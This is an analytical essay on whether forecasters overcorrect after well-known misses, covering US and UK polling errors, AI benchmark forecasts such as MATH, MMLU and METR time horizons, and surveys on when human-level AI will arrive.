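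Weighting a poll by recalled vote can overcorrect if some people no longer admit to having voted for Trump. Suppose a pollster interviews 100 people who voted in 2024, half for Trump and half for Kamala Harris. Five of the Trump voters now plan to vote Democratic and tell her that they didn't vote in 2024. The others have not changed their minds, so the Democrats lead by 55 to 45. The pollster finds only 45 people who recall voting for Trump, concludes that she has missed some, and counts those 45 as 50. The Democrats' lead falls from 10 points to about 5, because she has given loyal Trump voters extra weight to make up for defectors who were already in her sample.

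The example exaggerates the effect. In *Total Recall Bias*, Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting estimated before the 2026 election that the effect was lowering Democrats' standing in a typical national poll by 1 or 2 points. They also described a second source of error. Before Virginia's 2025 election for governor, pollsters assumed, on average, an electorate that had split in 2024 much as the whole state did. According to the exit poll, the people who turned out had backed Harris by 11.7 points, about twice her margin in the state.

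Morris thinks turnout explains most of the 2026 miss. His own polls weighted all adults by their 2024 vote, and respondents who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result. The error arose when pollsters used models to decide who was likely to vote, and the models that relied most on voting history seem to have done worst. He concedes that his check would miss some kinds of non-response, for example if Trump voters who had switched sides were less willing to take surveys.

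If he is right, pollsters may not have overcorrected. In 2024, according to Pasek and colleagues, most polls assumed an electorate much like that of 2020, but turnout rose in places that had backed Trump and fell in places that had backed Biden. Pollsters who make the same assumption every time will underestimate Republicans when Trump's supporters turn out in large numbers and underestimate Democrats when those supporters stay at home. The direction of the error can therefore change even if pollsters have not adjusted for earlier misses.

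Pollsters did have a reason, though, to distrust strong Democratic poll results. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, reports that Democratic supporters were more likely to take surveys, which looked like the overrepresentation of Democrats in earlier polls. But they were also more likely to vote, so a pollster who treated their enthusiasm purely as a flaw in the sample would have removed some real support from the estimate.

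Accuracy also varied widely between pollsters. In *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, Stevenson (2026) found that average misses in six close Senate races ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times/Siena poll to 7.2 for Emerson, which had polled only four of them. Every miss of more than 5 points underestimated the Democrat. Because the pollsters faced the same voters in the same month, a change in national mood cannot explain the differences in accuracy. But their methods differ in many ways, and a ranking doesn't show which of these mattered.

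### Britain in 2015 and 2017

British polls went through a similar reversal a decade earlier. The final polls before the May 2015 general election showed the Conservatives and Labour about level, but the Conservatives won by about 6.5 points. The polling industry's own inquiry attributed the error mainly to samples that contained too many Labour supporters.

Some pollsters responded by changing how they recruited people, or by weighting for education or interest in politics. Others, including ICM and ComRes, relied less on whether people said they would vote, and more on how often people of the same age and social class had voted in the past. That lowered Labour's share, because its supporters tended to be young or poor, and those groups had often not voted.

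At the next election, in June 2017, the main pollsters' final figures showed an average Conservative lead of about 8 points, but the party won by about 2.5. The signed error in the Conservative lead (result minus polls) had gone from +6.5 in 2015 to −5.5, which would mean an absorbed share of about 1.8 if nothing else had changed. An outsider who added the 2015 error to the 2017 polls would have forecast a lead of 14.5 points, which was 12 points too high.

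Much else had changed, including Labour's leader and its appeal to young voters, so the differences between pollsters are more informative than the average. ICM's final poll had the Conservatives ahead by 12 points and ComRes's had them ahead by 10, while Survation's, which still relied largely on what people said about their own intention to vote, had them ahead by 1. This is some of the better evidence that forecasters can overshoot when they correct a well-known bias. Morris found something similar in 2026, when turnout models based on past behaviour again seemed to cause the error.

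### Pollsters' changes or Trump's absence?

The small error in 2022 has two obvious explanations. Either pollsters had fixed the problem, or it arises only when Trump is on the ballot and brings out supporters whom polls don't reach. If the first explanation were sufficient, the bias should not have returned in 2024. Polls had also been accurate in 2018, before the largest error of the series in 2020. The second explanation fits every election from 2016 to 2024, but it predicts an average error near zero in 2026, when the polls were 3.5 points too favourable to the Republicans.

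A mixture of the two fits somewhat better. Suppose that without changes of method, polls would still underestimate the Republicans by 4.6 points in presidential years and be accurate in midterms. The 2024 error then implies that pollsters' changes had moved their figures 1.9 points towards the Republicans. The same changes would have made the 2026 polls overestimate the Republicans by 1.9 points, a little over half of the actual error. That is close to what Nuttycombe and colleagues estimated for past-vote weighting, but both figures are rough, and the rest of the error would still be unexplained.

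The choice between these explanations determines which past elections to use when correcting polls. The next table shows the signed error that would have remained under different rules. The last row averages only earlier elections of the same type, presidential or midterm, since 2016. The 2026 figures use Morris's estimate, which covers a slightly different set of polls.

| Correction | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 | Typical error (root mean square) |
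|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.6 | −0.6 | +2.7 | −3.5 | 3.2 |
| Error at the previous election | +4.5 | −5.2 | +3.3 | −6.2 | 4.9 |
| Average error since 2016 | +3.0 | −3.2 | +0.9 | −5.5 | 3.5 |
| Average error at elections of the same type | +1.5 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −3.3 | 1.9 |

Correcting by the latest error was the worst rule because the error kept changing direction. Correcting midterms and presidential years separately worked best, and even in 2026 it did no harm. But that rule is easy to pick in hindsight. In 2020, a user would have had only one earlier presidential election to work from and no strong reason to ignore the accurate polls of 2018.

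Six elections are too few to confirm the pattern. The three with Trump on the ballot had the three most positive errors, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the type of election made no difference. Even that overstates the evidence, because people noticed the pattern before testing it. Trump was also on the ballot in all three presidential elections and in none of the midterms, so his effect is indistinguishable from that of presidential elections in general. A presidential election without him would help distinguish them, but it would be only one case.

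Having thousands of polls doesn't solve this, because polls for the same election share much of their error and together count as little more than one observation. The average polling errors in these six elections have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so reliably detecting a 3-point change in bias would take about 16 elections before the change and 16 after it, or 64 years of national elections held every two years. Even the direction of the 2022 error is uncertain. Pasek and colleagues found that polls slightly overestimated Republicans that year, but Morris describes 2026 as the first time since 2012 that polls had underestimated Democrats overall, which implies that they didn't in 2022.

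Pollsters could measure part of their own adjustment before an election by weighting the same interviews with both the old method and the new one, then publishing the difference. If the new method moves the result 2 points towards the Republicans, someone using the poll knows the size of that adjustment and can avoid adding the same 2 points again. She still won't know how large the old bias would have been this time.

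## How AI forecasters reacted to the misses of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. It covered four *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved by 30 June in each of the next four years. The forecasters' miss became widely known in July 2022, when Steinhardt reported the first results.

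The largest misses were on two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of problems from American contests for strong high-school students, and solvers must work out each answer rather than pick one from a list. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it, while the best AI system scored about 7% when MATH came out in January 2021. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, taken from practice exams and similar sources. Random guessing scores about 25%, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and specialists working in their own subjects would score about 90%.

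### How large was the old bias?

Hypermind's forecasters expected top scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%, or 37.6 and 10.4 points higher than expected. Both results were in the far upper tail of the forecasts. The misses on the other two benchmarks were smaller. AI systems improved somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at recognising images altered to fool them.

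Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express on some questions, which may have made their ranges too narrow. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The group gave roughly a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%. AI reached that level four years early.

The 37.6-point miss is an unreliable measure of bias, because it was entirely due to one model. Google's Minerva raised the top MATH score from about 7% to 50.3%, and Google released the result on the day the forecasts were due. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been nearly 6 points too high. The contest's longer-range forecasts are better evidence of bias. They put the MATH score for June 2025 at just over 50%, which Minerva reached about three years earlier.

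In his report, Steinhardt admitted that he had thought the contest's MATH forecasts were aggressive, and guessed that most machine-learning researchers would have predicted less progress than the contest's forecasters did. He encouraged those researchers to publish forecasts for the following year.

### The first forecasts after the publicity date

Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 on 17 July 2022, after an hour's exercise with his research group. The actual top scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU.

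In his published reasoning, he made no explicit adjustment for the previous year's miss. For MATH, he extended the recent trend, which gave 85.1%, then guessed that progress would slow to 60% of its earlier pace, which gave 71%. He also listed possible improvements, such as training larger models, and estimated how much each would add. He then moved his forecast up a little towards the one on Metaculus. If the miss affected his numbers, it did so by changing how he worked them out. A user who looked for a stated adjustment would have found none and might have added one herself.

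The median forecasts on Metaculus were 74% for MATH and about 83% for MMLU, and Steinhardt judged them slightly better than his own. Hypermind ran its contest again, and the results on the two benchmarks were very different. The 2022 forecasts in the table are the contest's medians in mid-July, four weeks before it closed.

| Benchmark | Forecast made | Top score at the time | Hypermind forecast for next June | Outcome | Signed error |
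|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2021 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MATH | 2022 | 50.3% | 64.1% | 69.6% | +5.5 |
| MMLU | 2021 | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| MMLU | 2022 | 67.5% | 72.5% | 86.4% | +13.9 |

On MMLU, the gain the forecasters predicted was 56% of the actual gain in the first round, but only 26% in the second. The final result again fell far outside their range. Steinhardt calculated that a model combining the strengths of two existing ones would score 74.2%, so the forecast was low even for existing technology. He said publicly in July that Hypermind's figure looked too low, when the forecasters still had a month to change it. One participant suspected that the platform attracted less informed forecasters and that showing them the current score anchored them to it.

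Hypermind's MATH forecasts improved a great deal, but the improvement is hard to attribute to a correction for bias. Anyone forecasting just after a 43-point jump would naturally allow for larger gains than before. Progress also slowed to 19 points in the second year, so forecasts were less likely to fall short.

Suppose a user had added the 2022 errors to the new forecasts. On MMLU, adding 10.4 points would have raised Hypermind's forecast to 82.9% and cut its error from 13.9 points to 3.5. The same correction would have raised the Metaculus forecast to about 93%, moving it from about 3 points too low to 7 points too high. It would also have corrected Metaculus for another group's miss.

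On MATH, adding 37.6 points to either forecast gives a score above 100%. She could avoid this by correcting the ratio of right to wrong answers instead. In 2022 the actual ratio was about seven times the forecast ratio, and applying that factor to the Metaculus forecast of 74% gives 95%, which is still 26 points too high. On MMLU, this method gives about 88% for Metaculus, slightly closer to the outcome than the original forecast. So whether correcting the Metaculus forecast would have helped on MMLU depends on whether she adjusts the points or the ratio, while on MATH either adjustment would have made the forecast much worse.

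The small negative error on MATH doesn't show that Metaculus forecasters overcorrected. The paper behind the 69.6% score also described a technique that added about 10 points, but the contest's rules excluded it because of its training data. If the rules had allowed it, the Metaculus forecast would have been about 6 points too low instead of 4 too high.

### The persuasion tournament

The most direct evidence that forecasts already included an adjustment comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear war, and tried to persuade one another. One participant cited the MATH result from Steinhardt's contest and took it as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

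But the panel as a whole still underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to the actual outcomes. The table includes QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

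| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the benchmark figures are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, an unbiased panel's figures should average about 50% over many such questions. The experts were close to 50% on QuALITY but low on the other two benchmarks, and the superforecasters were low on all three. The four outcomes are not independent, because the same advances in language models probably contributed to all of them. They are therefore weak evidence of the exact size of the bias, but they make it unlikely that the panel had removed it.

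The warning from one participant shows that the news had reached the tournament, but not that it had changed the median forecast. A user who took the warning as proof that the panel had adjusted would have dropped a correction that the forecasts still needed. The gap between experts and superforecasters also lasted. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that both groups had underestimated the pace of progress over the previous 18 months, superforecasters by more.

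The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts during the tournament. In the first stage, which they mostly answered around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the top score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50.3%. Steinhardt suggests that they hadn't allowed for Minerva, perhaps because they ran out of time. When they later raised their forecasts, they may only have been catching up with the current score. A user comparing the two stages could easily mistake this for a correction of past bias.

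The tournament began around the publicity date, so there are no earlier forecasts from the same panel to compare, and its absorbed share is unknown. Across all the questions with known outcomes, most of them not about AI benchmarks, individual participants did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was substantially more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it did not beat the algorithm either.

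### Underestimates of some things and overestimates of others

By 2023, "forecasters underestimate AI" was a common summary of these results. Prieto's July 2023 review of Metaculus's AI tournament supports that summary only for benchmarks. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress, but this was offset by their overestimates of computing power and paper counts. Their forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

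The overestimates were often large. When progress fell short of the median forecast, it was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. A user who raised every AI forecast because of the MATH result would have made these errors larger.

Prieto also doubts that all the questions measured AI progress. Some were about the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others were about the number of papers that would appear over about six months, which may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the forecasts came due before or soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they are better evidence of the old bias than of any reaction to it.

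Even forecasts about computing could miss in different directions. In the persuasion tournament, both experts and superforecasters predicted that the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost between about $100 million and $180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate in 2023 and expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025. Total supercomputer power and spending on the largest AI model are different quantities, so a correction measured on one should not go into a forecast of the other.

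The tournament's participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Participants also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as the machines actually did. A user who concluded from the AI results alone that the participants were too cautious about new technology would have corrected these forecasts in the wrong direction.

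The forecasters' known record could also have misled a user before the MATH miss. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, done a month before the Hypermind contest opened. It found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. A user who corrected for this would have lowered the MATH forecast of 12.7%, which was already far too low.

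### Researchers' dates for human-level AI

The forecasts so far concern scores and quantities that can be checked within a few years. AI researchers' forecasts of when machines will match humans at everything are harder to judge. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report two surveys of people who had recently published at leading AI venues, one in summer 2022 with 738 respondents and one in October 2023 with 2,778. Both largely repeated a 2016 survey.

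They asked about human-level AI in two ways. *High-level machine intelligence* means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* means that machines could meet the same standard in every occupation. Both questions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The table gives the year by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance of each.

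| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after barely moving in the previous six years. (The 2022 date was originally 2059. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in a preprint of the same paper, attribute the change to 2060 to small revisions in code and data cleaning.) The shift may reflect researchers correcting for their earlier underestimates.

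The 13-year shift was probably a real change of opinion. Respondents who gave a year for a stated probability expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than those who gave a probability for a stated year. In 2023, the two formats gave waits of 17 and 34 years for a 50% chance. This gap is larger than the shift, but both surveys used both formats, and even the longer wait in 2023 was shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022. Grace and colleagues also found the shift statistically significant among respondents who answered in the same format. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues held similar views to the rest.

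The cause is much less clear. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys, so even researchers who hadn't heard of the misses had reason to expect human-level AI sooner. The 2022 survey also ran from 12 June to 3 August, so some people may have answered before Minerva's result and others after Steinhardt's report. This means the survey is not a clean sample of opinion from before the misses were publicized.

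If researchers had decided that their forecasts were generally too late, one might expect them to have moved most of them earlier. They did so for 21 of the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, but moved 11 later, and the average date moved only one year earlier. The date for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027. This pattern could still reflect a correction for bias, since researchers may have thought that their bias applied mainly to distant milestones, but it is also what one would expect from people reacting to news about particular abilities.

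Forecasts had also shifted a lot without a well-known miss. The date for full automation of labour moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. Answers about distant events seem unstable, perhaps because respondents rarely think about them in numbers. The two milestones are so similar that one would expect their dates to be close, yet in 2023 they were nearly 70 years apart.

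A user can at least check the forecasts for some of the narrower tasks. According to Planned Obsolescence, researchers in the 2022 survey expected AI to need years before it could write a good high-school history essay or answer factual questions better than an expert using a search engine. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did these things within months. The 2016 forecasts had underestimated progress in language and overestimated it in games and robotics, a difference that an average correction for "AI tasks" would have hidden.

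Forecasts of the date of high-level machine intelligence cannot be checked this way until it arrives or a forecast date passes without it. The size of the old bias, b, is unknown, so the absorbed share cannot be calculated. The miss on MATH cannot be used to estimate b, because an error of 38 percentage points on a mathematics test does not convert into a number of years on a forecast about all human work. A user may have other good reasons to expect human-level AI before 2047, but using them would mean making a new forecast rather than correcting a measured bias.

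A later survey could show whether the 2023 shift lasted. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, wrote that she had run another round in 2024 and that the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys, had not posted them on its blog by May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. This does not mean that opinion had moved back, because the institute's definition covered only mainly non-physical occupations and limited cost, and the date was conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such AI existed.

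## What forecasts for 2025 and 2026 show

By the end of 2024, forecasters had more than two years to learn from the misses on MATH and MMLU. Several groups have since published forecasts for 2025 and 2026, and many of the outcomes are now known. The remaining bias seems to vary with the forecaster and with what was being forecast.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. In it, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through posts on X or a newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, whereas AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had put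 the same milestone at 2047.

The respondents therefore tended to expect fast progress before they were asked about benchmarks. If their forecasts turned out unbiased, they might have learned from the earlier misses, or they might never have made such errors in the first place. AI Digest had no earlier round to compare them with. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but scored slightly worse, though chance could easily explain the difference in scores.

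Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model than its predecessors, and AI Digest updated some of the starting figures it showed respondents.

| Benchmark | Task | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| Cybench | Hacking-competition problems | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 |
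| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |

(RE-Bench has its own scale, on which 0 is the code supplied at the start and 1 is an expert's solution.)

The average signed error on the four percentage scores is +6.6 points, so the forecasts were a little low. But the errors have a standard deviation of about 12 points, which gives the average a standard error of about 6. With only four observations, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on each side, from about −13 to +26. The results are therefore consistent with a panel that has no bias, and also with one that has a bias of 24 points, the average of Hypermind's misses on MATH and MMLU in its first round.

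If 24 points were the old bias, the absorbed share would be about 0.7, with an interval from −0.1 to 1.5. That interval is too narrow, because Hypermind's forecasters were different people forecasting different benchmarks, and because scores on the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to rise together, so the four errors carry less information than four independent ones would.

Several of the errors also have causes that have little to do with optimism or caution. On Cybench, AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct figure, they would have forecast 72% and halved their error. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting figure was too high. The 71.7% for o3 came from the best of five attempts, but the survey's rules allowed only one, and the best qualifying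 score at the time was about 62%. Respondents who started from 71.7% were therefore about 10 points too high, which may partly explain the overestimate.

The OSWorld result is shaky for two other reasons. Epoch AI first reported an outcome of 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. The benchmark's makers had altered most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents were partly forecasting scores on a different test.

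The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because two large errors happened to offset each other. People who answered before the o3 announcement gave a median about 30 points too low, and those who answered afterwards gave one about 10 points too high. About a third of the ranked forecasters were in the early group, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), and the combined median came out at 40%. The early group had had as long as anyone to learn the lesson of MATH but still did not foresee the sudden jump, while the later group was reacting to it. A user who saw only the combined median would have concluded that the panel had got rid of its bias, even though neither group's forecast was accurate.

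Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On each of the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, which is close to the intended 80%. On a question about company revenue, only 58% did.

### Revenue and public concern

The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025 (that month's revenue multiplied by 12) was $16 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion, so respondents underestimated it by nearly half. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

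Forecasters may have fixed only the error they had read about. The reviews of 2022 and 2023 had focused on benchmarks, and the 2025 forecasts did well on those. Other underestimates are also consistent with this. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", and Epoch AI counts that as having happened.

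However, about 40% of the $14.4 billion shortfall in the median revenue forecast came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the combined figure had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given $21.8 billion from the updated figure. The rest of the shortfall came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8, while many respondents seemed, from the reasons they gave, to expect it to double or triple.

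Some respondents may have misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which would be lower, but Epoch AI doubts this mattered much. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, only two were clearly thinking of the full year, and anyone who multiplied the survey's starting figure would have reached the same number under either reading.

The two kinds of question also differ in how wrong a forecast can be. No score can exceed 100%, so a forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low, whereas revenue has no ceiling. The ratio of right to wrong answers on a benchmark has no ceiling either. The four benchmark outcomes, measured by that ratio, were on average 1.3 times the forecasts, and the revenue outcome was 1.9 times the forecast. The benchmark forecasts still look better than the revenue forecast, and far better than Hypermind's first MATH forecast, where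 the outcome's ratio was about seven times the forecast's.

Epoch AI points out that forecasters also had poorer data on revenue than on benchmarks. There is no earlier revenue forecast from these respondents, so nobody knows whether they had a previous bias to correct. The error on public concern may be even less informative, because Epoch AI suspects that many respondents chose a round number such as 1% or 2%.

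### Forecasters who expected too much

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. Ten months later, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group divided the actual progress on each quantity in the scenario by the predicted progress, so that 1 means on schedule. It put the overall pace at about 0.65.

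The group got that figure by averaging across categories such as revenue, computing power and benchmark scores. The average across the 15 individual predictions is higher, at 0.75, but seven of those predictions were about computing power, which the group considers less important.

The scenario's largest clear overestimate was on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%. The scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion. Forecasts in the AI Digest survey erred in the same directions, but the two are not independent, because members of the AI Futures Project helped design the survey and some of them answered it.

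The result for one prediction depended on which version the group graded. A graph released with the scenario showed AI systems handling longer and longer programming tasks, but the curve contained a mistake. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed and 1.04 times as fast as the group's model actually implied.

The 0.65 figure does not by itself show a bias, because the scenario described what its authors thought was the most likely course of events, and their median estimates were later. At publication, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, and Eli Lifland's was 2031. A scenario that runs ahead of its authors' medians will usually look too fast even if the medians are perfectly calibrated.

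The gap has also narrowed. According to Todd, by autumn 2026 events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, and revenue was well ahead of it. In the scenario, the leading company's revenue was $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third in the AI Digest survey. She is a useful case because she publishes her reasoning and later scores it. She reported in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, which she had forecast about a week before the o3 announcement. Her revenue forecast of $17 billion was much too low.

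In the same post, in January 2026, she made forecasts for the end of that year, including one for a measure developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR has a set of software tasks and an estimate of how long a human expert new to the project would need for each. AI systems usually succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR's model gives an AI system an even chance of success. This length is the time the human expert would need, not the time the AI system spends on the task. An 80% time horizon is always shorter because it requires more reliability.

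When Cotra made her forecast, the longest 50% time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By early March, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, she judged the forecast much too low. The new measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but ten months of the year remained. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

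She never wrote that she had lowered her forecast because of her overestimates the year before, and the adjustment she described was upward. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised that to 24 in case progress had become faster. For an index that combines 37 benchmarks, she just extended the trend. The top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she forecast 169.

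Cotra may still have adjusted her forecast without mentioning it. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the 50% time horizon at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. A time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would grow in a year to about 16 hours at the slower rate and about 31 hours at the faster rate. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours is roughly halfway between the two. A forecaster who had recently overshot might hesitate to trust the faster trend, but so might anyone who thought one year was too little data, and her record does not show whether she adjusted.

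Her revenue forecast for December 2026 doesn't match her explanation of it. Her forecast for 2025 had been far too low. For 2026 she forecast $110 billion and described this as roughly a fivefold increase, which was her best guess for the growth in 2025. But $110 billion is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from. A user who read the explanation would think she had corrected for her miss, but the growth factor had fallen slightly, from about 3.8 in her previous forecast. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, so the forecast will probably be too low again.

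In August 2026 Cotra reviewed ten other forecasts she had made in January, about tasks instead of scores. In each of five areas she had named one task she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. AI systems had already finished a Pokémon game and got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, both of which she had rated likely. They were still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, which she had rated unlikely. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

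She was wary of turning this into a correction. She did not think she should mechanically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, because she had chosen the tasks partly for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI systems. She also recalled several people whose views she respected telling her in January that the same forecasts were probably too bold. Following their advice would have moved her forecasts further from the outcomes.

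### The expert panel

The people in the cases so far follow AI closely and mostly expected rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a broader group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025.

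The gap is less precise than it looks. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means GPT-5.2 solved five, and the expert forecast of 14% amounts to about two. The best earlier models had solved one each, though not all the same one. But the question resolves on the best result, so the final figure cannot fall below 33%, a level the experts had expected to take another five years to reach.

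This is more telling because the institute that runs the panel had published its own paper on such underestimates two months before the survey. If the panel's members had read it, they had better reason than most panels to know of the bias.

In a later round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. That result was already close to the experts' median forecast for the end of the year.

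Whether the panel was too cautious depends on which trend is used for comparison. If 80% time horizons double at the same rate as 50% ones, the 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 hours by the end of December at Greenblatt's historical doubling time, almost exactly as the panel forecast, and to 5.6 hours at his doubling time for 2025. The panel expected 96% of the gain on the first trend but only 47% of the gain on the second. They seem to have trusted the long-run average over the faster recent pace, or to have reached the same number in some other way.

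Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, says he made a similar mistake and later corrected it. His early forecasts were often halfway between the older trend and the faster one. He also says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had changed his approach on both points, and he says his forecasts then became more accurate. He forecast an 80% time horizon of 6 hours, which in October he thought was on track. So at least one panel member had already built an adjustment into his forecasts, and the panel's median doesn't show it.

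The panel as a whole has raised its forecast slightly. The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how important a technology AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 stands for something like electricity and 9 for something like agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times, so turnover cannot explain the rise, but nine months of news about AI could.

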